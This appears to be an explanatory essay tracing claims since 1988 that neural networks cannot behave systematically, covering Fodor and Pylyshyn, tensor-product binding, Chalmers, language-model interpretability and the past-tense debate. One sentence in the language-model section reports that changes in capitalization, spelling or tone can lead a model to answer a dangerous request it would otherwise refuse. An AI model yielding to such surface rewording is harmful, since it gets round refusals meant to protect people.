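# How claims that neural networks cannot systematize have fared, 1988 to 2026

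## What systematicity means and how to score a claim that networks lack it

A mind has systematicity if, when it can understand "John loves Mary", it can also understand "Mary loves John", and likewise for other rearrangements of the same parts. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, the kind of computer model behind today's AI systems, could not account for this property of human thought. Critics have since made similar claims about how networks handle verb endings, invented command languages and arithmetic, and about image generators and large language models (networks that learn to predict the next word in large amounts of text). Only some of these claims named a system and a task, so that they could turn out wrong. How well they predicted what networks would do matters because people now make similar arguments about whether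 larger models will be able to help with biological weapons, break into computers or carry out AI research.

### Networks, training and tests

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that may be positive or negative. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. The weights start out random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates the usual form of training with a network that sorts photographs of faces. The training procedure presents a photograph, compares the network's output with the correct answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, a cycle that may be repeated hundreds of thousands of times. The network is then tested on photographs that were not in the training set.

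*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains the issue with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences of the form "a is F". Suppose an engineer trains a network on 90 of these sentences, which include every name and every predicate, and holds back the other ten. The network will get the ten new sentences right if it has learned what each name and each predicate contributes, twenty pieces of knowledge in all, but not if it has only stored the 90 sentences one by one. Correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training is called compositional generalization.

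If the engineer trains the learner on all 100 sentences, the test can't distinguish the two ways of learning, because both give the same 100 correct answers. Evans's remedy was to enlarge the language by teaching the learner a new name in the single sentence "z is F", then asking about "z is G" and "z is H". A learner that has the parts can answer immediately, while one that has only stored 100 sentences has no basis for an answer. Much of the later experimental work varies this idea by controlling the training distribution (the range and frequency of the examples a network learns from) and then testing the network outside it, or "out of distribution".

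### Properties that come apart

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Systematicity concerns what a speaker or thinker can do. Productivity is the ability to handle an unlimited number of new expressions, as when a speaker keeps adding "and" clauses to a sentence and listeners keep following.

In Evans's language, a speaker who knows the twenty parts is systematic, and the language is compositional, but neither is productive, because the language has only 100 sentences. A speaker who has memorized all 100 also answers every rearrangement correctly, without composing anything. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, call this outcome compositionality, because the inputs and outputs look compositional regardless of the process that connects them. In process compositionality, by contrast, the speaker works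 out the whole from the parts. People may well do both, composing some sentences and using phrases like "better late than never" as single memorized units.

Systematic behaviour therefore does not prove that a speaker works from parts alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes someone who understands "the dog is asleep" and "the cat is awake" and so also understands "the dog is awake". That person may be drawing on the two familiar sentences as wholes, as well as on their words. A compositional language also does not guarantee a systematic learner, since an engineer can train a network to recognize "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". People are not perfectly systematic either, so networks should not have to meet a standard that people do not. The same entry raises the question whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without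 a watch" also understands "within a watch".

Systematicity also comes in degrees. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) revives a scale that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences only if each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. For example, it can handle "Mary loves John" after seeing "Mary loves Jim" and "Jim loves John". A quasi-systematic learner can also do this inside embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can use a word in a position it never occupied in training. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity brings no productivity, because a sentence longer than any in training must put at least one word in a new position.

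A related distinction is between lexical and structural generalization, which *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) illustrates with examples from COGS, a test of new combinations of known parts. In lexical generalization, a known word appears in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." In structural generalization, a known type of phrase appears in a new position or at a new depth. For example, training includes "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the object contains a prepositional phrase, and the test uses the same type of phrase as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Several studies found that networks trained on small datasets of this kind did much better on lexical generalization than on structural generalization. Whether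 a model counts as generalizing compositionally can therefore depend on which kind is tested.

### Three kinds of "cannot"

The oldest complaint is that networks do not explain why minds are systematic. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that, since training can produce a network that is systematic or one that is not, systematicity in a network is a lucky accident, whereas in people it is pervasive. A network that passes every test does not answer this complaint, which already grants that some networks could pass. Opponents replied that a classical architecture, a system that stores structured symbols and operates on them according to their structure, is no better off. A programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John", so classical theories need extra assumptions too. Russin and colleagues split the 1988 challenge into a prediction that networks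 will fail where people succeed and a "mere implementation" objection that any network that does succeed has only rebuilt a symbol system out of units. Test scores can contradict the prediction but cannot settle the objection.

A much stronger claim is that no network of a given design can behave systematically, however it is trained. A single counterexample refutes it. The claim was never tenable for all networks, because engineers can wire a network to mimic a computer's circuits, and such a network can do whatever a symbol processor does. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that an argument from the general features of networks would also rule out networks that implement classical systems and, since the brain is itself a network, systematic people. The version still debated is narrower and concerns whether a network of a named design learns to behave systematically from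 examples, without an engineer setting the weights by hand.

The remaining claims are about scaling, namely that present systems fail and that scale alone will not fix them. In 2024, McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues surveyed researchers in the area for *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*. Respondents broadly agreed that current models had not solved compositional behaviour, and they doubted that scale alone would solve it.

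Such claims are hard to score because the word "scale" is ambiguous. It ordinarily means larger models, more data and more computation. Moisio and colleagues point out that bigger datasets are usually more diverse, but that researchers can also increase diversity on its own. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the accuracy of vision models dropped by 27 to 95% on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. More training images of the same kinds did not fix this, but a wider range of concepts and combinations helped, even when the dataset stayed the same size. A sceptic who predicted that "more data" would not solve the problem would be right if the phrase means more images, but could be wrong if it means more varied ones. Below, "scale" therefore means only model size, quantity of data and computation, unless otherwise stated.

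### Rules for scoring

Experiments alone have not settled the dispute. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) noted that the many empirical studies up to then had convinced neither side, and argued that one must first establish what counts as compositional behaviour. Scoring a prediction likewise requires first establishing what counts as systematic behaviour, and five questions settle most of that.

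1. Which system? A small network that has seen only a few thousand invented sentences is weak evidence about a language model that has read much of the web.
2. Which task? The answer should fix the degree of novelty (a new pairing of words, a new position, a greater length) and the score that counts as success.
3. Which aids? A model may get worked examples, room to write out steps, or a calculator. A claim about unaided networks and a claim about whole systems can have different fates.
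4. By when? A date matters most for optimists. One success can refute an undated "networks cannot", but no amount of waiting refutes an undated "networks will".
5. What result would count against it? If the claim's author never said, a reader has to infer this from the wording, before looking at how things turned out.

Both passes and failures on a test can mislead. Vegner and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to match pairs of shapes by whether the two members were the same or different. Some animals succeeded by responding to how much variety a display contained, without grasping "same". Networks find such shortcuts too, so a pass counts only if the task requires the ability being tested. A network may also fail despite having well-structured internal representations, because a later stage of processing doesn't use them, just as a young child may know that a hidden toy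 still exists but not reach for it. Behavioural scores can refute claims about behaviour but give only indirect evidence about a network's internals, so deciding between these readings takes mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

Researchers also dispute which tests are fair. In 2019 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed, roughly, that the training data must show each operation applied to every kind of input it is applied to in the test. The pizza sentences break that rule, because nothing in the training set establishes that such a phrase can be a subject. Moisio and colleagues consider the rule too strict, and note that its proposers treat it in one place as sufficient for fairness and in another as necessary. They seem right that it is too strict, since a test that supplied every type of combination in advance would leave little structural generalization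 to measure. Still, the dispute limits what a failure can establish. A failure shows that the network did not draw the inference from the data it was given, which is much weaker than showing that it cannot.

A claim can receive one of four verdicts. It is refuted if a system within its scope, using only the aids it allowed, passed a sound test. It is true only of the systems tested if the reported failure was real but later systems passed. It is still standing if nothing within its scope has passed. It is too vague to test if no result could count against it. One passage in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) is nearly too vague to test. It says that networks can behave systematically but that doing so is not "straightforward" for them, and it predicts "some difficulties". Until someone specifies a task and an error rate, almost any error would support that prediction and no success would refute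 it.

The same questions apply to optimistic predictions. If someone predicted that scale alone would be enough, and the system succeeded only after engineers added a calculator, the prediction has not come true. An optimistic prediction also fails if the predicted success doesn't arrive by its deadline, just as a sceptical claim fails when a network does something the claim ruled out.

### How a failure can disappear

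When a later system passes a test that an earlier one failed, the cause may be a change in scale, training data, architecture, written steps, reinforcement learning or tools. Success through any of these can refute a claim that networks will fail "however trained", provided the system has the design the claim covers and uses only the aids it permits. Only success through scale alone can refute a claim that "scale alone will not" work.

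Russin and colleagues think scale is perhaps the most important difference between modern networks and those of the 1980s. Training data can differ in amount, variety and form. Meta-learning, for example, changes the form by training a network on many small tasks, so that it learns how to pick up a new one from a few examples.

The main change in architecture was the transformer, which dates from 2017 and underlies current language models. Earlier recurrent networks read a sentence word by word and had to compress everything read so far into one running summary. In a transformer, each position can draw information directly from the others. From the word at each position, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, the kind of information to retrieve for this position), a key (the kind of information it offers) and a value (the content it will pass on). The network measures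 how well each query matches each key, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to give each position a weighted average of the values. This lets it connect a verb to an object several words away. Training alone determines which queries match which keys. The design contains no explicit grammatical rules, so the old objections seemed at first to apply unchanged.

In chain of thought, which came into wide use in the early 2020s, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes each new one, so it can spread a long calculation over many short stages. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights according to rewards, for instance by favouring attempts that end in a correct answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually by this method, to use long chains of thought. Some models can also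 use tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. A model that writes and runs a short program to multiply two numbers has solved the problem, but its success is no evidence that the network itself can multiply.

New models tend to differ from old ones in several of these respects at once. To credit one of them for a change in performance, someone has to vary it while holding the others fixed, and companies rarely publish such comparisons for their largest models.

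Contamination, in which test items or close copies of them were in the training data, can produce the same rise in scores with no gain in ability. This happens easily once a test and its answers are on the web. The best safeguard is to use fresh items written after the model's training. Even when no items were copied, the training data may contain the structure being tested. Moisio and colleagues report that in 2025 Ahmad Jabbar and colleagues gave sentences of the pizza type to language models that had already trained on ordinary text. The models had no trouble, although they had never seen the test sentences. But ordinary English is full of subjects like "the pizza in the oven", so the structure was not new to these models, and their test was easier than the one the small networks failed.

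## Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks

In the 1980s many psychologists and philosophers took up connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks. Some expected it to replace the older theory that thinking is computation on symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn started from a fact about people and argued, without reporting an experiment, that any mind of which this fact is true must operate on structured symbols.

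Classicists and connectionists agreed that minds have internal states that represent the world, but disagreed about whether those states have parts. In a classical architecture, the mental representation of John loving the girl contains representations of John, of loving and of the girl, much as a sentence contains words. Mental processes respond to how these parts are arranged. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a unit or group of units stands for a whole thought, and units are related only causally, by exciting or inhibiting one another.

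### The premises

The argument begins with the premise that thought is systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Such a learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can say the other. They can, however, know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how people combine words, not how many they know. Because understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, thought must be systematic too.

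Fodor and Pylyshyn believed the premise holds for animals too. Otherwise, some animals could learn to pick a picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick one in which the triangle is larger. They were prepared to bet that animal minds are not generally like this, though they allowed for special cases such as a fixed response to the shape of a predator.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought the argument from productivity was sound, but it depends on the idealization that people could understand infinitely many sentences. Nobody ever understands more than a finite number, so a connectionist could reject the idealization. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematicity instead, which doesn't depend on this idealization because it already shows up in four-word sentences.

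The next premise is that structured symbols explain systematicity by default. Suppose that English allows sentences made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. A speaker who has mastered this rule then learns "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" together. The explanation also requires each word to mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Idioms break that condition. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket", and systematicity fails here too, as the theory predicts.

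The same reasoning applies to inference. A classical system that can infer "P" from "P and Q and R" does so by detaching one part of a conjunction, and it can use the same operation to infer "P" from "P and Q".

The third premise is that networks of associations offer no such explanation. A network might have one node for "P and Q and R", another for "P and Q" and a third for "P". The labels are only for the reader, and the node for "P and Q" has no part that means "P". An engineer can therefore connect "P and Q and R" to "P" and leave "P and Q" unconnected. The design allows a mind that simplifies premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six, or a mind that simplifies only premises it acquired on a Tuesday. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that on this theory such gaps should be normal, and connectionists should find systematic minds surprising.

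Fodor and Pylyshyn considered two ways connectionists might account for systematicity. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading connectionist, had proposed units that stand for a person in a role, such as John-as-agent. But if John-as-agent and John-as-patient are unrelated units, a mind could have one without the other, and so might be able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. A connectionist could also stipulate that every network with a node for "John loves the girl" has one for "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this describes systematicity without explaining it. They wanted a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and the only one they knew of was classical architecture.

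Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude with a dilemma, which Brian McLaughlin later restated in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism cannot explain the systematicity of thought, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a system of structured symbols, it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

### What the concession leaves to predict

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that brains are networks, and they had "no objection at all to networks as potential implementation models". They compared brains to the VAX, a common computer of the time. Electrically, a VAX is also a network in which excitation spreads between simple elements, yet it runs programs that manipulate symbols. They left connectionists four options: to insist on unstructured representations, to accept structured representations but keep association as the only mental process,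 to offer networks as an account of how brains implement symbol systems, or to confine networks to part of the mind, such as drawing statistical inferences.

Given this concession, the argument predicts only that a network that does not implement a symbol system should have arbitrary gaps in what it can do. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, who defend the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), accept this reading. They say that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn set no limit on what networks can implement, but that a training method that reliably produced such networks would. They deny that anyone has found such a method.

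The argument's weak point is that the 1988 paper gives no procedure for deciding whether a successful network implements a symbol system. A defender can therefore count every failure as evidence that networks cannot systematize and every success as an implementation of a symbol system. Much of the later dispute has been about how to decide which networks are implementations.

### Smolensky's tensor products

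Some connectionists rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's description of connectionism. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so the dispute could not be about whether representations have structure. In the best-known attempt, Paul Smolensky used an operation called the tensor product to attach each word to its role in a sentence.

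A small example shows how it works. Let each name and each role be a pair of numbers: John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so it can be left out. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the names, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would both come out as (1, 1), and the difference between them would be lost. Smolensky's method instead multiplies every number in the name by every number in its role, which gives a grid, and then adds the grids together. With a semicolon between rows, the two sentences are:

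John ⊗ subject + Mary ⊗ object = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

Mary ⊗ subject + John ⊗ object = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

The two sentences now have different grids, and the network can use either grid to find who fills a role. To find the subject, it multiplies each row by the subject pair (1, 0), number by number, and adds up the results. For the first sentence, the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is John. The same step on the second grid gives (0, 1), which is Mary. Multiplying by the object pair (0, 1) instead gives the other name in each sentence. This works because multiplying the subject pair by itself in this way gives 1, which keeps the subject's name, while multiplying it by the object pair gives 0, which removes the object's name.

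With such simple numbers, each cell of the grid stands for one name in one role, which looks like Hinton's John-as-agent. But the method also works with other numbers. If John = (0.6, 0.8), Mary = (0.8, −0.6), subject = (0.8, 0.6) and object = (0.6, −0.8), "John loves Mary" becomes [0.96 −0.28; 0.28 0.96]. No cell in this grid stands for John, Mary or either role, yet multiplying the grid by the subject pair still returns (0.6, 0.8), which is John. This answers the complaint about unrelated units, because the same pair of numbers represents John as subject and as object, and the same operation binds him to either role.

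In their 1990 reply, which Chalmers (1993) quotes at length in *Connectionism and compositionality*, Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a representation are only "imaginary". In a classical system, the parts are physically present whenever the whole representation is, so they can cause things to happen. In Smolensky's grid, they argued, the parts exist only in the mathematician's description. They also complained that a systematic network is a lucky accident. Smolensky could wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John", but the architecture would equally let him pair "John loves Mary" with the last of the Mohicans.

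### Chalmers's network and Hadley's levels

Chalmers answered both objections. The 1988 argument would rule out even networks that implement classical systems, and he traced this fault to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, a network in which each concept has its own unit. They asserted that nothing would change if a concept were a pattern over many units. Chalmers thought the difference was crucial because a pattern, unlike a single dedicated unit, can vary with the role a concept plays, as it does in Smolensky's grids.

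He also used neural networks to test whether a process can use a representation's structure without first taking the representation apart. His language had five names and five verbs, which make 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 matching passives such as "Michael is loved by John". One network, of a type invented by Jordan Pollack, learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to unpack it again. A second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its passive. He trained it on 75 pairs. For the 50 active sentences he had held back, its output unpacked into the correct passive every time, and a network trained to turn passives into actives did equally well.

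This is good evidence against the claim that a process can be sensitive to structure only if the parts are explicitly present, since the second network never extracted a name or a verb. It is weaker evidence of human-like systematicity, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. Chalmers observed that people can learn the passive without encountering more than half of all possible sentences, and he did not offer the network as a model of learning.

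Hadley's levels of systematicity, which depend on where each word appeared in training, make the limitation more precise. With 75 sentences drawn at random from 125, every name had almost certainly appeared as both subject and object. Chalmers's test therefore required only weak systematicity, whereas Hadley thought people are strongly systematic. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder listed several models that their designers or others had presented as meeting the 1988 challenge, but judged it generally unclear whether they did.

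Chalmers replied to the complaint about the last of the Mohicans that a brain wired slightly differently might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. For him, the question was whether a system that develops under ordinary conditions reliably turns out systematic. A complete connectionist theory would therefore have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and show that normal development produces it. He said connectionists had done only the first, because so little was known about development. His requirement is close to what Woydt and colleagues now ask for, and it turns a dispute about architecture into one about learning, which experiments can address.

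### Are people as systematic as the argument needs?

Other critics attacked the first premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn had conceded that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and had set idioms aside as exceptions. If people turn out to be only roughly systematic, a theory in which the mind's architecture guarantees systematicity predicts more of it than people have.

In *Getting real about systematicity*, written for a volume marking 25 years of the debate, Stefan Frank complained that both sides had relied on small invented languages and that nobody had shown symbol systems to be any more systematic in practice. He trained two models on the same 702,412 sentences of written British English, about 7.6 million words. One was a recurrent network with no symbolic parts, and the other was a symbolic grammar that gave a probability to each of its rules, such as "a noun phrase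 can be a determiner followed by a noun". He then tested both on 361 sentences from three novels, recording the probability each model assigned to every word before it appeared. He also swapped between one and nine pairs of words in the sentences to see whether the models could detect the change.

The grammar did slightly better on intact sentences, and its predictions worsened more on scrambled ones, as one would expect of the more systematic model. But the difference was one of degree, as both models got worse gradually with more scrambling, and their estimates correlated at about 0.9 even for badly scrambled sentences. The network's estimates also accounted better for how long human readers spent on each word. Frank concluded that if symbol systems are necessarily systematic, his network was at least nearly so, and that if networks cannot be systematic, neither was his grammar.

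His measure is lenient, however. Much of the skill in predicting the next word comes from knowing which words are common and which tend to occur together, so two models that share this knowledge will correlate strongly even if they differ on the rare sentences where only structure helps. His results count against a sharp divide between the two kinds of system on ordinary text, but they provide little evidence about reversals like John and Mary's, because few of his test sentences would have isolated them.

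### Language models and the shrinking gap

Large language models revived the question because these networks handle ordinary language fluently without built-in grammatical rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (August 2025). The five authors, some of whom had spent years documenting what networks get wrong, concluded that a gap in compositionality between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before".

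Part of their case is everyday experience. In conversation, language models do not seem to have the piecemeal knowledge of someone who learned a language from a phrase book, and they can combine things that probably did not appear together in their training data. One model, for example, wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Other evidence is quantitative. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and the new sentences that language models produce mostly follow the rules of syntax. So even an early model was doing more than retrieving stored sentence patterns, although grammatical novelty does not show that the model got the meaning right.

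The failures that Griffiths and colleagues list differ in kind from those predicted in 1988. Changes in capitalization, spelling or tone could lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. The statistics of the training data could also interfere with reasoning. People share some of these weaknesses. Like language models, they judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by how believable its conclusion is. The review included no new head-to-head test, so "smaller than ever" is the judgement of well-placed experts, not a measurement. It is also more than a year old, and the models it describes are no longer the best.

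Griffiths and colleagues' explanation of how networks came to generalize systematically matters more for the 1988 argument. They report that new architectures did not solve the problem by themselves, since networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still often failed to generalize systematically. They credit scale, along with training that gives a network practice at the right kind of generalization. Their main example of such training is meta-learning, though Woydt and colleagues dispute how much the best-known experiment with it achieved. Griffiths and colleagues also stress that the successful networks learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as human language, computer code and mathematics.

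They therefore propose that symbolic rules and neural networks belong to different levels of explanation, using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. A theory at the computational level describes the problem a system solves, while one at the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. Symbolic rules may describe the problem that English speakers have to solve, and something more like a neural network may describe how their minds approximately solve it. On this view, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that symbols capture the structure of thought, but wrong to infer that the mind's machinery consists of symbols.

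### How names meet roles inside a model

The 1988 argument was about representations, as Vegner and colleagues point out, whereas most modern tests measure only behaviour. Some researchers have therefore looked inside language models to find out whether the models have rebuilt a symbol system.

One well-studied case concerns the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to …", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Griffiths and colleagues describe the mechanism researchers found in the model's attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. The copying heads work largely regardless of what they copy, much as a rule with a variable applies to any name put into it. But small changes in wording that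 a human reader would hardly notice can break the mechanism, whereas they would not break a general rule.

Feng and Steinhardt found something closer to Smolensky's idea in 2024. According to Vegner and colleagues, sufficiently large language models use "binding vectors", patterns of activity that work like matching tags to mark which things in a text belong together. A model that has read about two people and two cities can use these tags to track who lives in which city. But the experiment used verbs whose subject and object cannot be swapped, since a person can live in a city but not the reverse. It therefore revealed a mechanism that *could* make a model systematic, without testing whether the model handles "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" by the same means.

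Researchers have also moved operations from one context to another. They take the pattern of activity that a model produces after a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and insert it while the model processes unrelated text. The model then begins to produce opposites. This is stronger evidence than finding information in a network's activity, because it shows that the pattern changes what the model does.

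Other studies suggest that neural networks do not represent information as tidy symbols. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas reported in 2025 that language models spread words and phrases across many attention heads and layers rather than building them as systematic combinations of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well, but the street map implicit in its behaviour contained impossible roads, and it produced far fewer valid journeys when the researchers forced it off its chosen route. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on problems generated by recombining a few hidden quantities. The network failed on new combinations, even though the researchers could read the quantities from its internal activity. It succeeded only after they added a second network that took the quantities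 explicitly as input.

### Refutation or mere implementation?

By the standard Fodor and McLaughlin used against Smolensky, a classical representation has its parts physically present whenever the whole is present, and processes operate on those parts. Language models meet this standard in some places. A transformer keeps a separate record at each position in the text, so "John" and "Mary" remain distinct items that later steps can look up, and Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to the way a conventional computer retrieves data from memory. In other places the models don't meet it, because phrases are spread across components and mechanisms stop working after a slight rewording. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between a symbol system built out of network units and something so different that psychology could do without symbols. The available studies support that view,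 although they cover only small parts of a few models.

Even if the symbol-like parts of networks prove extensive, the claim that networks merely implement a symbol system would still need defending. If a network only implemented a symbol system, the symbolic description would explain everything psychologically interesting about its behaviour. But people and language models both let their beliefs affect their judgements of logical validity, and a theory that represents only logical form gives no reason to expect this. A classical theorist can attribute the effect to limited attention or a separate process, which may be right but concedes that symbols are only part of the explanation. Chalmers made a similar point with a parody in which two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, tell the first cognitive psychologists that because conditioning is an established fact, any adequate theory of the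 mind can only be an implementation of behaviourism. The parodied argument fails because a theory can account for conditioning without being only a theory of conditioning, and the same is true of compositionality.

On the explanatory reading, the 1988 claim is that being a network does not explain why minds are systematic. This claim still stands. The failures of networks trained from scratch support it, since they show that neither the transformer design nor systematic data is enough. The further conclusion, that the mind is not a network at the psychological level, does not follow, because the explanation could lie in how a network learns. Language models show that one kind of learning history reliably produces fluent, largely systematic behaviour, but not that children have such a history. Current models learn from trillions of words, whereas Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human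 learner receives between 10 and 100 million, and models trained on that much text are less capable. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how nature produces only systematic minds, and connectionists still lack a worked-out answer for humans. Classical theorists, in turn, have yet to explain how a child's brain comes to have the right symbols and rules.

On the behavioural reading, networks that learn associations without a built-in symbol system will show arbitrary gaps. Later networks have refuted this claim. Chalmers's network had no such gaps across its small language, and developers have since trained many language models that handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" when they read them. The evidence about language models comes mostly from everyday use, but gaps were supposed to be the normal case, and they would be hard to miss in systems that so many people use. A defender can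 still reply that these networks must have learned to implement a symbol system during training, but that version of the claim is too vague to test until someone says in advance what would count as *not* implementing one.

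## The English past tense and rules applied to new items

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from the general design of networks, but another critique from 1988 concerned one network and one task, forming the past tense of English verbs. Most verbs add "-ed", but some, such as "sing" and "go", are irregular. In 1958 Jean Berko found that children extend the regular pattern to words they have never heard. Children who learn "rick" as the name of an action tend to say "ricked" for the past tense. Psychologists call such experiments wug tests, after another of her invented words. Many children also say "comed" for a while after first saying "came" correctly. Researchers took both findings as strong evidence that children learn a rule.

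### A network with no explicit rule

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland set out to reproduce rule-like use of the past tense without an explicit rule. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from wax balls pressing against each other. A rule can describe the shape, but the process that forms it contains no statement of that rule.

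Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds so that a fixed set of units could represent words of any length. "Came" has three triples: the start of the word with "k" and "a"; "k", "a" and "m"; and "a" and "m" with the end of the word. One unit for every possible triple would have meant more than 40,000 units, so they used units that respond to features of the sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. The network had 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense, with every input unit connected to every output unit.

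The connections all started at zero. When an output unit was off but should have been on, the training procedure added 1 to its connections from every active input unit. When a unit was on but should have been off, the procedure subtracted 1 from those connections. Connections from inactive input units did not change.

A miniature version with eight input and eight output units shows how such a network can learn both a rule and an exception to it. Each input pattern switched on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception, 1-4-7, stayed the same. The network first trained on the exception and a single regular pattern, and mostly got both right. It then trained on all 18 patterns, and after ten rounds it was wrongly swapping the exception too, much as a child says "comed". After 500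 rounds it got nearly everything right, because the connections from units 1 and 4 had grown strong enough to override the rule when both units were on.

The full network was first trained on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then 410 others were added, most of them regular. Its performance on the common irregular verbs dipped and recovered, as children's does. Rumelhart and McClelland also tested it on 86 new verbs. It got over 90% of the output features right, and for the irregular verb "cling" it produced both "clinged" and the correct "clung".

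### What Pinker and Prince thought was missing

The score is much lower when one counts whole words. The network gave the correct past tense as its only clear answer for 48 of the 72 unseen regular verbs, or 67%. For another 12, it gave the correct form alongside a wrong one. It gave no clear answer for six, including "jump" and "soak". Its stranger answers included "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".

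In *On Language and Connectionism*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince argued that these errors had a common cause. A rule that adds "-ed" to any verb stem, they explained, doesn't depend on what the stem sounds like. It needs a variable, a placeholder that any stem can fill. The network had only links between particular sound features. If a new verb shared too few features with the training verbs, or shared them with verbs that changed in conflicting ways, no answer would stand out from the noise.

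They also objected that the sound triples could not distinguish *algal* from *algalgal*, two words of the Australian language Oykangand, because both contain the same triples. The network could also easily learn patterns found in no human language, such as saying every word backwards. And because its only input was sound, it had to give verbs that sound alike the same past tense, but English speakers say that a bell "rang" and that police "ringed" a building, because the second verb comes from a noun and verbs made from nouns are regular.

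Pinker and Prince also argued that the training schedule caused the dip in performance, since the dip began when the 410 extra verbs were added. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the schedule by saying that children's vocabularies grow suddenly, and had excused the network's errors by noting that Berko's young subjects gave the regular form only 51% of the time. The second defence is weak because children outgrow such errors, and adults have no trouble forming the past tense of "soak".

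By the standards applied to sceptics, the 1986 paper therefore claimed too much when it said that the system had learned the essential characteristics of the English past tense. But Pinker and Prince attributed many of the network's failures to its connectionist architecture, which is a testable prediction about other networks.

### The retest of 2018

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the experiment with a type of network developed for machine translation. One recurrent network reads the verb sound by sound, and another produces the past tense sound by sound, using attention to look back at the input. This removes the problem with *algal*, because the network keeps the sounds in order. The network had no built-in knowledge of which sounds are similar. It trained on about 3,200 verbs and got 98.9% of the unseen regular verbs right.

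This result refutes the claim that a network with no built-in variable for verb stems cannot learn the regular past tense. It doesn't show which change was responsible, since the new network had a different architecture and more than seven times as many training verbs. It also doesn't rule out that the network had learned something like a variable. Attention allows it to copy each sound of the stem in turn and then add an ending, which is close to applying the rule. Kirov and Cotterell set aside the question of whether networks learn rules, and said the computations inside their network were opaque.

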